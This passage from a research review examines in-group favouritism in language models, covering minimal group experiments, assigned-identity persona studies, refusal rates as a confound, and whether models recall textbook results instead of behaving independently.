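GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed no label effect in the costless task and almost none when giving had a cost. Leng and Yuan found group effects more often in higher-capacity models. The near-maximal scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-terra fit that pattern, but the results for Astra, Sonnet and Opus do not. Wording doesn't explain Astra's result, since it showed no label effect under any of the four versions.

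The models did not all reach this result in the same way. Astra split the points 5–5 in 590 of 592 replies during the live rounds, so its log contained almost only even splits, and it kept splitting evenly. Chen describes this egalitarianism as self-fulfilling. When the partisan script replaced its own history, Astra favoured its own group by 5.61 points, and with the reversed script it favoured the other group by 6.72.

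Astra's own record had almost no effect on its allocations. Its favouritism was 0.23 when it saw only its own scripted allocations and 4.96 when it saw only those of others. Sonnet 5.5 showed a similar but smaller gap, at 1.61 and 3.63. So these models can treat both groups equally when other agents do, and still favour their own group when other agents favour theirs. In a live society of Astra agents, no agent starts the favouritism, but a few agents running on GPT-5.6-terra might.

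Opus 5.5 mostly did not follow the partisan script (favouritism of 0.83), but it did follow the reversed one (−3.23). It also rewarded the generous outsider in the personal exception, by 4.02 points. Reciprocity alone would not produce this pattern, because the generous candidate in the partisan script belonged to Opus's own group, and Opus hardly rewarded it.

Chen suggests that a model can have a built-in reluctance to favour its own side. Post-training is a plausible source, since developers have reason to discourage favouritism and little reason to discourage kindness to outsiders, but Chen tested no base models and so can't confirm this. The study also doesn't show how widely Anthropic's models share the reluctance. Haiku 4.5 showed a partisan bias of 7.21 points and Sonnet 5.5 showed one of 5.74, and Chen did not test the company's most capable model.

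## Refusals and recognition of the experiment

A post-trained model may refuse to divide points by group, which leaves the researcher with nothing to score. It may also recognise Tajfel's experiment and reproduce the result described in its training data. Either problem could make arbitrary labels appear to have a stronger effect than real identities. Recognition would mostly add favouritism under arbitrary labels, because Tajfel's experiment used them, while refusals may mainly remove answers when the groups are real religions or nationalities.

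Joy Bose, an independent researcher, ran into both problems in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, which repeats classic psychology experiments on language models. The minimal group part used only OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B.

### The same task with and without its name

The canonical version of Bose's task uses the familiar groups based on a preference for Klee or Kandinsky. The altered version gives the groups nonsense names and assigns members by coin flip. Bose wrote it to overlap as little as possible with text the model might have learned from, but acknowledges that nobody can verify this.

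Each version had a named and a blind condition. In the named condition, the system prompt named the psychological effect being studied. In the blind condition, the model got the same task, presented as a routine allocation exercise with no psychological vocabulary. Bose also gave the model either no persona or a one-sentence persona, which was agreeable ("warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly") or disagreeable (sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others). Bose ran 160 trials of each of the twelve combinations.

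Despite the paper's title, Bose did not measure recognition. Bose did not ask the model to identify the experiment, and a model in the blind condition could still have identified it from the two groups and the points. The experiment's name can also act as a hint, because a prompt that mentions in-group favouritism suggests how to behave, even to a model that was not trained on text about Tajfel. Bose proposes separating the effect of recognition from the effect of the hint by giving the model a wrong name for the experiment, but has not yet run that test.

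In the study's other experiments, naming the experiment sometimes had a large effect. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, a participant judges the length of a line after several other people have given the same wrong answer. Without a persona, gpt-oss-120B never followed the group in the blind condition, but it followed the group in 83.3% of the critical trials in the named condition. In some replies, it gave the correct length and then changed its answer to agree with the others. Two Llama models almost never conformed in either condition. Naming also had no effect when Bose tested whether gpt-oss-120B would continue a failing project because of money already spent. A model that knows what a study is about doesn't always produce the expected result, so researchers have to check each effect separately.

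### How often the model refused

| Version | Condition | No persona | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | Blind | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Canonical | Named | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Altered | Blind | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Altered | Named | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Bose at first missed these refusals. The software that sorted the replies looked for phrases with straight apostrophes, but the model wrote curly ones, so the refusals ended up among the unreadable answers.

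Bose reports that either persona made refusals 5 to 12 times rarer, although the difference was only 2.6 times in the altered, named condition. Having an assigned identity may make the model more willing to take part, but group membership alone is evidently not enough, because the task already assigns the model to a group. Bose suggests testing a persona that consists only of a name.

Naming the study raised refusals by about 9 points for the painters' groups and lowered them by about 9 points for the nonsense groups. Bose argues that the name leads the model to treat the fictional task as a harmless exercise and not as real discrimination. This is plausible, but each version used only one scenario, and the margins of error on the individual rates reach 7 points.

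### Favouritism in the remaining answers

Bose's favouritism index is the in-group's points minus the out-group's, divided by the total. In the named condition, with no persona or the agreeable one, the index ranged from 0.215 to 0.248 for the canonical groups and from 0.134 to 0.146 for the altered ones. This is equivalent to giving the in-group member roughly 6.1 or 6.2 points out of ten in the canonical version and 5.7 in the altered one. With the disagreeable persona, the index fell to about 0.08 in both versions. Bose gives 0.35 as the human benchmark.

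These figures leave out the refusals, so Bose warns against comparing them directly. It is possible to work out how much the refusals could matter. If a model refuses a share r of the trials and has an average index f in the rest, its index over all trials must lie between

(1 − r)·f − r and (1 − r)·f + r

because the missing divisions could at most have given everything to one side. Without a persona, this puts the canonical index anywhere from −0.07 to 0.43 and the altered one from 0.02 to 0.23. The ranges overlap so much that the refusals alone could account for the difference.

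With the agreeable persona, there were too few refusals to close the gap between the canonical and altered indices. Even in the worst case, the canonical index would be at least 0.185 and the altered one at most 0.178. Random variation between trials could still close a gap that narrow.

The two versions differ in whether the groups are based on a shared taste or a coin flip, a difference that has sometimes affected favouritism in people. The extra favouritism in the canonical version may therefore come from this difference rather than from memory of the textbook.

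A bigger gap is that Bose reports the index only for the condition that names the study. Without knowing whether gpt-oss-120B also favours its group when it isn't told what the study is about, we can't tell whether naming the study creates the favouritism.

### How refusals distort a comparison

Suppose a model would divide points between colour groups in the same way as between religious groups. In 40 of every 100 trials it would give 8 points to its own group and 2 to the other, and in the other 60 it would split the points evenly. The true average gap is 2.4 points for both kinds of label. The model always answers when the groups are colours, but refuses some of the divisions between religions. The numbers in this table are invented.

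| Labels | Trials the model refuses | Gap, refusals dropped | Gap, refusals counted as even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | None | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Religions | 30 chosen at random | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Religions | 30 of the 40 unequal divisions | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Religions | 40 of the 60 equal divisions | 4.0 | 2.4 |

Dropping the refusals gives the right answer only if refusing is unrelated to how the model would have divided the points. Colours appear to produce almost three times as much favouritism as religions if the model refuses when it would otherwise have discriminated, but less than religions if it refuses mostly when it would have been fair.

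The last case could easily happen in a study that combines several religions. A model might be especially careful about Jews and Muslims, refusing many questions about them and dividing the points evenly in the rest. It might answer most questions about other religions and favour its own side. Dropping the refusals would then give more weight to the religions about which the model is least careful.

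### Refusals by real group

Several studies have compared refusals across real groups, but none included colours or invented names. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted each of 41 groups into 800 hostile requests, such as one for an essay against giving the group important jobs in technology firms. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B all refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often, among religions, when it was Taoists. Mexicans were among the three nationalities with the most refusals in every model, while Americans, Canadians and the French were consistently among those with the fewest.

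Dividing points is a much milder task than writing abuse, so these rates don't carry over to a minimal group experiment. Studies that assign the model an identity are a closer match. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B answer a survey about abortion as 627 personas. Over three runs, the model refused at least once for 75.0% of the personas whose race was given as "Other", compared with 8.1% of the White personas. The rate was 61.2% for personas who had not finished high school and 4.2% for those with some college education. Excluding these refusals would make the sample whiter and better educated than designed.

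Religion had a smaller effect in *Divine LLaMAs* (2024). Llama 3 8B refused 7.70% of the time as a Jewish persona and 7.39% as a Muslim one, among its highest rates. The Llama 2 models almost never refused as a non-religious persona.

The pattern of refusals also varies widely between models. *VISTA* (2026) compares six models that answer questions about pictures of people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the time when the person was Asian and 49.1% when the person was Middle Eastern, but four of the six models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. In *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (2024), refusals were least common for the religion category, and Llama refused more often for White identities than for Black women.

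Refusal rates probably differ among real labels, but a researcher can't correct for this with figures from another model or task. Arbitrary labels aren't a safe baseline either, since gpt-oss-120B without a persona refused between 10% and 19% of the divisions between nonsense groups. Studies should at least report refusals separately for each label and condition.

Bose also points to work in which researchers suppressed the internal activity behind refusals and recovered group preferences that the refusals had hidden. The same method could reveal how a model would divide points in the minimal group trials it refuses. But suppressing that activity changes the model, which might then divide points differently than the original would have.

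### The data-leakage argument

A model that answers every question may still be repeating what it has read. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) makes this argument about a different experiment, the naming game. In each round, two models from a population each pick an option, such as F or J, and both gain 100 points if they match or lose 50 if they don't. After many rounds with changing partners, the whole population tends to settle on one option. The researchers who ran the experiment described this as a social convention that emerged by itself.

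Barrie and Törnberg object that scientific papers about coordination games are probably in the training data. The models could be forming a convention as people do, or reproducing what they learned in training about how people play these games. Both explanations predict the same choices, so the choices alone can't show which is right.

To test whether models recognize the game, Barrie and Törnberg showed the instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled any theory in social science. Most of the models identified a coordination game and gave the best move after a match, which is to repeat it. Their predictions of how the game would end were less reliable.

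The current version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour, reports a similar test in which six 2026 models read the instructions from each simulation and tried to infer its purpose. They were right 65.2% of the time, compared with 50.8% for earlier models in a pilot that covered only 39 papers. In the 16 studies about bargaining or dividing a sum, the category closest to Tajfel's booklet, the 2026 models were right about 95% of the time.

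A model that knows the purpose of an experiment may not act on that knowledge, but the audit has some evidence that it can affect behaviour. The evidence comes from a simulation of the idea that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. When the prompt listed who was friends with whom, 60.7% of the three-agent groups ended in one of the patterns the theory predicts, and some agents mentioned the theory in their reasoning. When the agents had to infer the relationships from conversation, the figure fell to 34.4%. Hiding the relationships also made the task harder, so some of the drop may come from agents who misjudged them.

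### Altered tasks, invented labels and new predictions

Changing the surface details of a task can show when a model is simply recalling a study. When the prompt gave Llama 3.3 70B the agreeable persona and named the study, the model followed the wrong majority in 46.2% of Bose's standard Asch trials. The rate dropped to 3.8% when Bose replaced the lines with strings of symbols. By contrast, gpt-oss-120B kept more than half of its minimal group favouritism when nonsense groups replaced Klee and Kandinsky, so it can't have been relying only on a remembered passage about the painters.

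Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguises of this kind are enough, because a model can recognise the structure of a game even when its elements are renamed. Another of Bose's experiments supports them. People choose differently depending on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. gpt-oss-120B showed a larger effect of this kind on invented scenarios (0.787) than on the textbook one (0.619), but almost none in the blind condition. The model may have learned the general result expected of such experiments and applied it to new scenarios.

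Invented group names have the same weakness. They rule out learned attitudes, but their lack of meaning also makes the minimal group experiment recognisable. Models are less likely to recognise it in Lee's simulations, because hundreds of turns of compliments and gossip are unlike Tajfel's booklet.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend their naming game differently in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, pointing out that whether F or J will win can't be found in any textbook. In their experiments, a small committed minority could overturn an established convention, even though a model just playing the known best strategy should have kept to it. They also found that models assumed the game had only two players. A model that acted on that assumption would stick to its first successful choice, which would make it harder for a whole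 population to agree.

This defence works less well for the minimal group experiment, because textbooks report which group gets more. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede the same weakness for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer. People's choices in that game are equally well documented, and when the researchers informally asked models about their own choices, most cited the existing literature as the basis. A single division between Blue and Green, with no history, has the same problem.

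Behaviour that no textbook predicts is more convincing evidence that a model is not just reciting social psychology. Chen makes this argument using the scripted histories, after which models favoured the other group because their own group had done so. Chen also found that several of the OpenAI models gave more points to a cheater from their own group than to one from the other group, whereas people tend to judge a misbehaving member of their own group more harshly than an outsider who does the same thing. A model reciting social psychology would be expected to match the human result, unless it had learned the famous experiments better than the obscure ones.

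Flint Ashery and colleagues add that a model can recognise a game and still take its instructions literally, much as the few boys who guessed Tajfel's hypothesis did not always act on it. They admit that this is hard to test conclusively. Barrie and Törnberg suggest two possible tests, which are to look inside the model for signs that it remembers the experiment and to measure how much probability it assigns to the wording of the prompt. Even so, they consider the problem intractable without strict control over the training data. For the minimal group experiment, that would mean training a model on text with no account of Tajfel's findings and then checking whether it still gives more to Blue.

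## Assigned political, gender, ethnic and national identities

When researchers tell a model that it is a Republican or a Palestinian, any bias it shows is less likely to come from reciting Tajfel's result, but it could come from learned associations or imitation.

### Rating a stranger's feelings

People tend to feel less empathy for members of an out-group. To test whether language models do the same, Hou and colleagues used 6,050 short accounts by real people describing an event and the emotion it caused, such as sadness after dozens of job rejections. The system prompt gives the model an identity, for example "You are a white person". The question attributes the account to someone from the same group or a different one, and the model rates how strongly that person felt the emotion, from 0 to 100. The account stays the same whichever identities are assigned, so neither identity should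 affect the rating.

Hou and colleagues ran every combination of identities within three categories: race or ethnicity (18 names for four groups), nationality (21 countries) and religion (five). They averaged the ratings over the accounts to form a matrix with a row for each identity the model plays and a column for each identity it rates. Own-group ratings fall on the diagonal or, for race, in square blocks along it, because each group has several names. They then converted each cell to standard deviations from the matrix mean and calculated the gap as the average in-group cell minus the average out-group cell.

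| Model | Race or ethnicity | Nationality | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.73 (27 points) | 2.40 (29 points) | 1.97 (37 points) |
| Qwen-2-7B | 1.16 (5.2) | 1.09 (1.5) | 1.26 (3.1) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 (0.7) | 0.72 (0.5) | 0.46 (0.4) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.66 (0.8) | 0.33 (0.3) | −0.19 (−0.2) |

The figures in brackets are each gap multiplied by the matrix's published standard deviation, which converts it back to points on the 100-point scale. They are approximate because the standard deviations also cover ratings by and of an unspecified "person", which the gaps exclude.

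The models appear to share the same bias to different degrees when it is measured in standard deviations, but in points Llama-3.1-8B's bias is far larger than the others'. Mistral and the larger Llama favoured their own group by less than a point out of 100, which is statistically detectable for race and nationality but hardly matters in practice. The two Llama models belong to the same release and presumably learned from much the same text, so training on human writing does not automatically produce a large bias.

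Telling Llama-3.1-8B to stay in character by answering "in strict accordance" with its identity also raised the nationality gap from 2.40 to 3.78 standard deviations and lowered its average rating of everybody's emotions from 44 to 21. The same wording brought back the refusal problem. For race, Hou and colleagues had to drop 43% of the accounts under this prompt and 54% under a similar one. Many of the refusals came when a Caucasian or Latino persona was asked to rate a Black person. The other three models almost never refused.

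### What the matrix can separate

Every nationality appears once on the diagonal and equally often off it, so each persona's general generosity and the general attitude to each country cancel out of the gap between the diagonal and off-diagonal averages. The gap therefore contains only the same-label bonus and any effects specific to particular pairs of countries. The researchers' significance test is consistent with this because it shuffles whole rows and columns, which preserves each persona's and each recipient's general level.

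Feuds between particular countries can explain only a little of the remaining gap. In the matrix for Llama-3.1-8B, the lowest score is about 11 points, given by a Palestinian persona rating an Israeli, against an average of 44. A Ukrainian persona also gave a Russian a low score. But even if 40 of the 420 cross-national scores were as low as the lowest one, they would reduce the out-group average by only about 3 points, and the gap is about 29. Most of it must come from something that affects many pairs of countries, including those with no well-known conflict.

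The race figures are harder to interpret because the groups have different numbers of names. The six Hispanic names make up 42% of the people rated in the in-group cells but only 30% in the out-group cells, while the three Asian names make up 10% and 19%. In Llama-3.1-8B, Hispanic people received the highest ratings overall and Asian people the lowest, so some of the race gap comes from these overall differences in ratings. White personas also gave the highest ratings and Black personas the lowest.

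The race matrix helps rule out the repeated-word explanation, which Lee's experiment with Kappas and Tilons could not do. "A Caucasian" and "a European American" share no distinctive word, yet Llama-3.1-8B gave higher ratings across whole blocks of names for the same group, not only where the two names matched.

Some results depart from a simple preference for one's own group:

- As a Buddhist, Llama-3.1-8B made little distinction between religions. Hou and colleagues suggest that this reflects Buddhism's association with compassion. A general rule would have favoured Buddhists like any other group.
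- Llama-3.1-70B gave lower ratings to its own religion under both strict prompts, by 1.20 and 1.05 standard deviations (about 2 points). There are only five own-religion cells, and one cell in each matrix was more than 4.6 standard deviations below the mean. If it was an own-religion cell, it alone would account for most of the reversal.
- Mistral's nationality gap changed from 0.72 to −0.24 when the researchers rewrote the accounts in the third person.

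The published heat maps use colour without giving each cell's value, so readers can't fully estimate the separate terms behind these patterns from the paper alone. The paper also doesn't show how much of the gap is out-group derogation. Llama-3.1-8B gave higher ratings when either person had no stated group, so naming an identity tended to lower its ratings, but the summary gap doesn't show whether own-group ratings stayed above the no-group baseline.

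### Changing sides

Earlier work measured opinions instead of ratings of people. Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *Persona Setting Pitfall*, asked models how far they agreed with six statements typical of Republicans and six typical of Democrats, on a scale from −3 to +3. They asked each question 100 times, with no identity, as a Democrat and as a Republican. GPT-4o's average answers were:

| Assigned identity | Democratic statements | Republican statements |
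|---|---|---|
| None | 2.43 | −1.53 |
| Democrat | 2.84 | −2.54 |
| Republican | −0.54 | 0.90 |

GPT-4o leaned towards the Democratic statements by 3.96 points when assigned no identity. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama 2 leaned the same way. GPT-4o still leaned Democratic when told in a single prompt that it was both a Democrat and a Republican.

Dong and colleagues define in-group bias as the increase in agreement with the assigned side's statements, and out-group bias as the decrease in agreement with the other side's. Both measure agreement with statements rather than treatment of people. A Republican can oppose marijuana legalisation without treating any Democrat badly, so their "out-group bias" is not out-group derogation in the usual sense.

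By these definitions, the Republican identity produced an in-group bias of 2.43 and an out-group bias of 2.97, while the Democratic identity produced 0.41 and 1.02. Dong and colleagues conclude that out-group bias is at least as strong as in-group favouritism. Part of the difference comes from the limits of the scale. GPT-4o already agreed so strongly with the Democratic statements that the Democratic identity could raise its agreement by at most 0.57 points. The actual increase was 0.41, or 72% of the maximum. Its agreement with the Republican statements could fall by at most 1.47 points and fell by 1.02, or 69%. For the Republican identity, the shares are 54% and 55%. As shares of the maximum possible change, the two biases are practically equal in GPT-4o.

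Llama 2 is different. When assigned a Republican identity, it made 65% of the possible shift toward rejecting the Democratic statements but only 18% of the possible shift toward accepting the Republican ones. Post-training may be the reason, since it could allow a model to stop endorsing liberal views but make it reluctant to assert that "No one can feel naturally homosexual". Gemini refused to respond to that statement.

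When GPT-4o was assigned a Republican identity, its lean changed from 3.96 points towards the Democratic statements to 1.44 points towards the Republican ones. The researchers recommend assigning the disfavoured identity to reduce bias because the distance between the two sets of answers fell, but that comparison ignores the change in direction. The average over both assigned identities is a better indication of the model's underlying lean, and it was still about 2 points towards the Democratic statements. Telling the model not to discriminate by political stance only reduced the original distance to 3.00.

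### Gender and cultural values

The gender version used ten hostile statements, five about men and five about women. GPT-4o rejected both kinds, but with no assigned identity it rejected those about women more firmly (−2.58) than those about men (−1.06). When assigned a male identity, it rejected the statements about men more firmly than before (−1.80) and those about women slightly less (−2.08). When assigned a female identity, it rejected the statements about men less firmly than with no identity (−0.54), but it also rejected those about women slightly less (−2.43), although in-group favouritism should have made it reject them more.

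Comparing GPT-4o's responses under the two identities gives a same-gender bonus of about 0.8 and a larger general tendency to protect women, of about 1.1. GPT-4o therefore rejected hostility to women more firmly than hostility to men even when assigned a male identity. ChatGPT also showed no out-group effect. When assigned a male identity, it rejected the statements about women slightly more than before.

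The claim that out-group bias is larger than in-group bias goes back to Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024), in *I Am Not Them*. They had three models rate their agreement with individualist and collectivist values from 1 to 9. The models played individualists in English, French and German, and collectivists in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. In ChatGPT, agreement with the opposing values fell 3.45 times as much as agreement with the assigned values rose. The ratio was 5.18 in Gemini and 1.84 in Llama 2.

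The limits of the scale distort these ratios further. Without a persona, ChatGPT scored about 7.5 on the values it was later assigned, so its agreement could rise by only about 1.5 points, and it rose by 1.15. Its agreement with the opposing values could fall by more than 6 points. The persona also includes an instruction to attach "extremely more importance" to individualism or collectivism, so giving the other a low score is close to following the instruction.

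### Similar personas and wrong answers

Agreeing with a false answer because of who gave it would be an error, unlike agreeing with a party's opinions. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this error in *Truth or Tribe*, using three agents, one subject and two peers. The subject has a one-sentence persona, such as a software engineer who values logical reasoning. It answers a multiple-choice question alone, then sees the peers' answers and chooses again.

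A model writes six versions of each persona, with similarity scores from 0.0 ("completely unrelated") to 1.0 ("almost same"). The peer with a score of 0.6 or more is the in-group, and the peer with a score of 0.4 or less is the out-group. The Persona Similarity Distance is the difference between the two peers' scores and ranges from 0.2 to 1.0.

In the main test, both peers give wrong answers, but different ones. The measure of favouritism is the Tribe Coefficient:

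Tribe Coefficient = P(subject adopts the similar peer's wrong answer) − P(subject adopts the dissimilar peer's wrong answer)

A coefficient of 20 means that the subject adopts the similar peer's error 20 percentage points more often. In another test, the subject sees only one peer, whose persona is either similar or dissimilar and who gives the same wrong answer in both cases. The table gives both results for MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions from many fields.

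| Model | Coefficient, distance 0.2 | Coefficient, distance 1.0 | Adopts error from similar peer alone | From dissimilar peer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3 | 20.8 | 38.3% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.0 | 20.3 | 34.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 35.5 | 75.5% | 72.6% |

The persona had less effect with a single peer than the large coefficients might suggest. Qwen3-8B adopted the lone peer's error about three times out of four, and the persona changed that rate by only 3 points. Across six benchmarks and three models, the difference was between 2 and 12 points. A weak preference can apparently determine which answer a model adopts when it is offered two wrong ones.

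Peer similarity mattered more when one of the two peers was right. At the greatest distance, GPT-4o scored 52.8% when both peers were wrong, 58.0% when the dissimilar peer was right and 87.0% when the similar peer was right. Lei and colleagues say that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored correct answers from dissimilar peers. That is a fair description of GPT-4o at this distance, but at a distance of 0.2, a correct answer from the less similar peer raised its score from 60.5% to 71.9%, close to the 72.9% it scored when the more similar peer was right.

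### Why similarity is not a minimal group

Lei and colleagues present their design as an adaptation of Tajfel's, but they replace arbitrary labels with similarity, which the 1973 follow-up removed from Tajfel's experiment. Two people with similar personas do not share a label, and the subject is not told that it belongs to a group. The experiment can show that a model trusts similar people more, but a model could do that without any group schema.

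A similar peer may also look better informed. In the sample prompt, the software engineer hears from a data scientist who emphasises analytical thinking and an artist who prefers intuition to technical analysis. Anyone might trust the data scientist on a technical question. But expertise can't be the whole explanation if the subjects vary in occupation, as the researchers intended. An artist should then often prefer the dissimilar expert. Lei and colleagues do not break down the results by occupation, so the share due to expertise is unknown.

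Their other tests do not settle the matter. Hiding the peers' personas brought the coefficient close to zero, but it also hid their apparent expertise. On MMLU, an older set of questions in 57 subjects, the coefficient was larger where GPT-4o's own accuracy was lower (a correlation of −0.70). The researchers interpret this as the model falling back on identity when a question is hard, but a model that doesn't know the answer also has more reason to rely on whoever seems qualified. The most effective remedy was telling the model to judge answers by their factual correctness and not by who gave them, which would suppress any use of the personas, reasonable or not.

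### Predicting what a partisan would say

Dong and colleagues interpret their results as showing that a model internalises its identity and divides the world into "we" and "they". Imitation is a simpler explanation. A model asked for an opinion as a Republican may just predict what a typical Republican would answer, and it can do that without a group schema or its own attitude to either party.

One of the study's checks supports this. The full identity prompt contained a party name and a sentence about how much government should do. With "You are a Republican" alone, GPT-4o's agreement with Republican statements rose by 2.59 and its agreement with Democratic ones fell by 3.24, slightly more than under the full prompt. With only the sentence about small government and free markets, the changes were 0.47 and 0.87. The twelve statements cover abortion, marijuana and adoption by same-sex couples,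 which that sentence doesn't mention. GPT-4o could not infer the Republican position on abortion from a rule of favouring its own side, so it must have already learned what that position is.

Assigning GPT-4o a Republican identity also changed its answers to the statements about men and women, although the prompt didn't mention gender. When the researchers asked for reasons, one of its answers as a Republican began "Many Republicans hold the view that", which suggests it may have been describing other people's opinions. This is weak evidence, because in other answers it wrote "As a Republican, I believe".

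In the nationality matrix, a model can't copy every judgement from text, because few people from Myanmar, for example, have written about how sad Argentines get. It could, however, have learned that people generally respond more to their compatriots and applied this to every nationality it plays. It would then be using a general rule to predict how the people it portrays behave. The larger gap under strict role-play instructions fits this account. So do the even-handed Buddhist and the cold Palestinian, who behave as a reader might expect of those particular characters.

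If the model is predicting how group members would answer, its answers should match theirs even when they are critical of their own group. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that could test this. Straattaal is a Dutch street language that many people look down on, and its speakers may have absorbed that low opinion. Models answered as speakers and as non-speakers, and 83 Dutch people from both groups did the same rating task. Overall, the models' responses resembled the human ones. The researchers caution that a measure of human attitudes may not measure the same thing in a model. Accurate prediction of human answers would also produce this resemblance.

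A more direct check would be to ask a model with no assigned identity how a typical Republican would answer, then compare those answers with the ones it gives when assigned a Republican identity. If they matched, there would be no reason to think the identity did more than indicate whose answers to predict. Dong and colleagues did not run this comparison.

### No arbitrary-label control

None of the four main studies repeated its task with arbitrary labels. The closest they came was to remove or neutralise the identity:

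| Study | Assigned identity | Outcome | Nearest control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Race, nationality or religion | Rated strength of emotion | "A person" |
| Dong and colleagues, *Persona Setting Pitfall* | Party or gender | Agreement with statements | No identity, "human", political independent or non-binary |
| Dong and colleagues, *I Am Not Them* | Individualist or collectivist | Agreement with statements | No persona |
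| Lei and colleagues | A similar or dissimilar persona | Adoption of wrong answers | Hidden personas |

These controls show that the assigned identity affects the answers, but they don't test whether a meaningless label would have the same effect. An arbitrary label would be difficult to use for opinion questions, because an invented group such as the Kappas has no position on abortion. Hou and colleagues' task could use one with almost no changes. A researcher could tell Llama-3.1-8B that it is a Kappa, have it rate the feelings of Kappas and Tilons in the same accounts, and measure how much of the 29-point gap remains.

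## Arbitrary labels compared with AI, human and model-family labels

Soffer and colleagues tested both arbitrary labels and real identities on the same task, whereas Lee and Chen tested only arbitrary labels and the persona studies tested only real identities. They measured how often a model abandons a correct answer because seven other participants all give the same wrong one, and varied whether those participants shared the model's label. The label was a colour, "AI" versus "human", or the name of a model family such as Llama.

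"AI" and "Llama" are real identity labels, but not human social identities like a party or a nationality. Very little text contains one Llama model's opinion of another, so a model has much less to imitate than when it plays a Republican.

### Seven wrong answers

The model first answers a multiple-choice question alone, and the researchers keep the question only if the answer is correct. They then ask the question again in a fresh context, with a list of seven earlier responses that they made up, such as "Participant 1 (Group Green): C". The conformity rate is the share of the questions they kept on which the model switches to the wrong answer on the list.

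Soffer and colleagues tested twelve post-trained open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used nine question sets, including a text version of Asch's line task, school and university science questions, and logic puzzles.

A short statement at the end of the system prompt assigns the group:

- For colours, it begins "You have been assigned to Group Blue" and adds that each of the others is in Blue or Green.
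- For AI and humans, it calls the model an AI assistant and adds that some of the others are "AI assistants like you" and some are human.
- For model families, it tells a Llama model that some of the others are Llama models "like you" and the rest are GPT models. GPT is always the out-group, since none of the twelve models is a GPT.

The prompts' wording is not perfectly matched. Both real-label prompts describe the in-group as "like you", while the arbitrary-label prompt mentions only an assignment. If this difference matters, it should strengthen the effect of the real labels.

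The models conformed on 13.3% of questions in the neutral baseline, where the prompt contains no group statement and the seven participants have numbers but no labels. A higher rate with an in-group majority indicates in-group favouritism, while a lower rate with an out-group majority indicates that the label made the models discount the majority's answer.

### Conformity by type of label

| Labels | In-group majority | Out-group majority | Gap | In-group, reasoning first | Out-group, reasoning first | Gap |
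|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 | 8.0% | 4.8% | 3.2 |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 | 8.1% | 7.4% | 0.8 |
| Own family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 | 8.1% | 4.7% | 3.3 |

The gaps are in percentage points, and Soffer and colleagues calculated them before rounding the rates.

The type of label made hardly any difference to in-group favouritism. Conformity rose by 3.1 points for colours, 4.2 for AI and 3.1 for model families. The colour and family effects are the same size, but only the colour effect is statistically significant, because the models varied more in how they responded to family labels. The AI effect was about one point larger than the colour effect, and their 95% intervals largely overlap (1.4 to 7.0 for AI, 0.3 to 6.0 for colours), though Soffer and colleagues emphasise that the AI label produced the strongest favouritism.

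The effect of an out-group majority varied widely with its label. A Green majority lowered a Blue model's conformity by 9.1 points, and a GPT majority lowered conformity in models from other families by 6.4 points. A human majority lowered conformity by only 1.4 points, which was not significant.

These averages include one unusual model, Llama-3.2-3B. It conformed on 40.8% of questions in the baseline, while no other model exceeded 16.9%, and every group label made it conform less, even an in-group one. Leaving it out raises all three in-group effects and makes the family effect significant. Llama-3.2-3B also inflates the out-group effect, but can't account for all of it. Even if a Green majority had reduced this model's conformity to zero, the other eleven models' conformity must have dropped by at least 6.2 points on average, from a baseline of about 10.8%.

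Swapping the colours changed very little, so the models were not simply responding to the word "Blue". Over all trials, models in Group Blue followed a Blue majority 14.1% of the time, and models in Group Green followed a Green majority 14.4% of the time. The rates for out-group majorities were 3.4% and 2.9%.

Soffer and colleagues describe the models' in-group favouritism as much smaller than people's, and the results of the human experiment they adapted support this. In that experiment, by Abrams and colleagues in 1990, conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority was in-group and fell to 8% when it was out-group. Relative to the baseline, however, the colour labels produced an out-group effect almost as large as the human one. Conformity fell by 68% in the models and by 75% in people.

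The majority was always wrong, so a model that ignored Greens kept its correct answer. A lower rate therefore isn't necessarily worse behaviour. To find out how much discounting Greens' answers hurts accuracy, the researchers would have needed trials in which the majority was right and the model started out wrong.

### Reasoning before answering

In the main experiment, the models had to reply with only a letter. When Soffer and colleagues asked them to explain their reasoning before answering, baseline conformity halved to 6.7% and most of the group effects became too small to be statistically significant.

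AI and human labels stopped affecting conformity, but colours and model families still had an effect. A Blue majority raised a Blue model's conformity by 1.2 points, and a Green one lowered it by 2.0. For model families, comparing the two majorities directly gives a significant gap of 3.3 points, about the same as for colours. The researchers say that only the arbitrary colour labels kept an effect, which is true when each rate is compared with the baseline.

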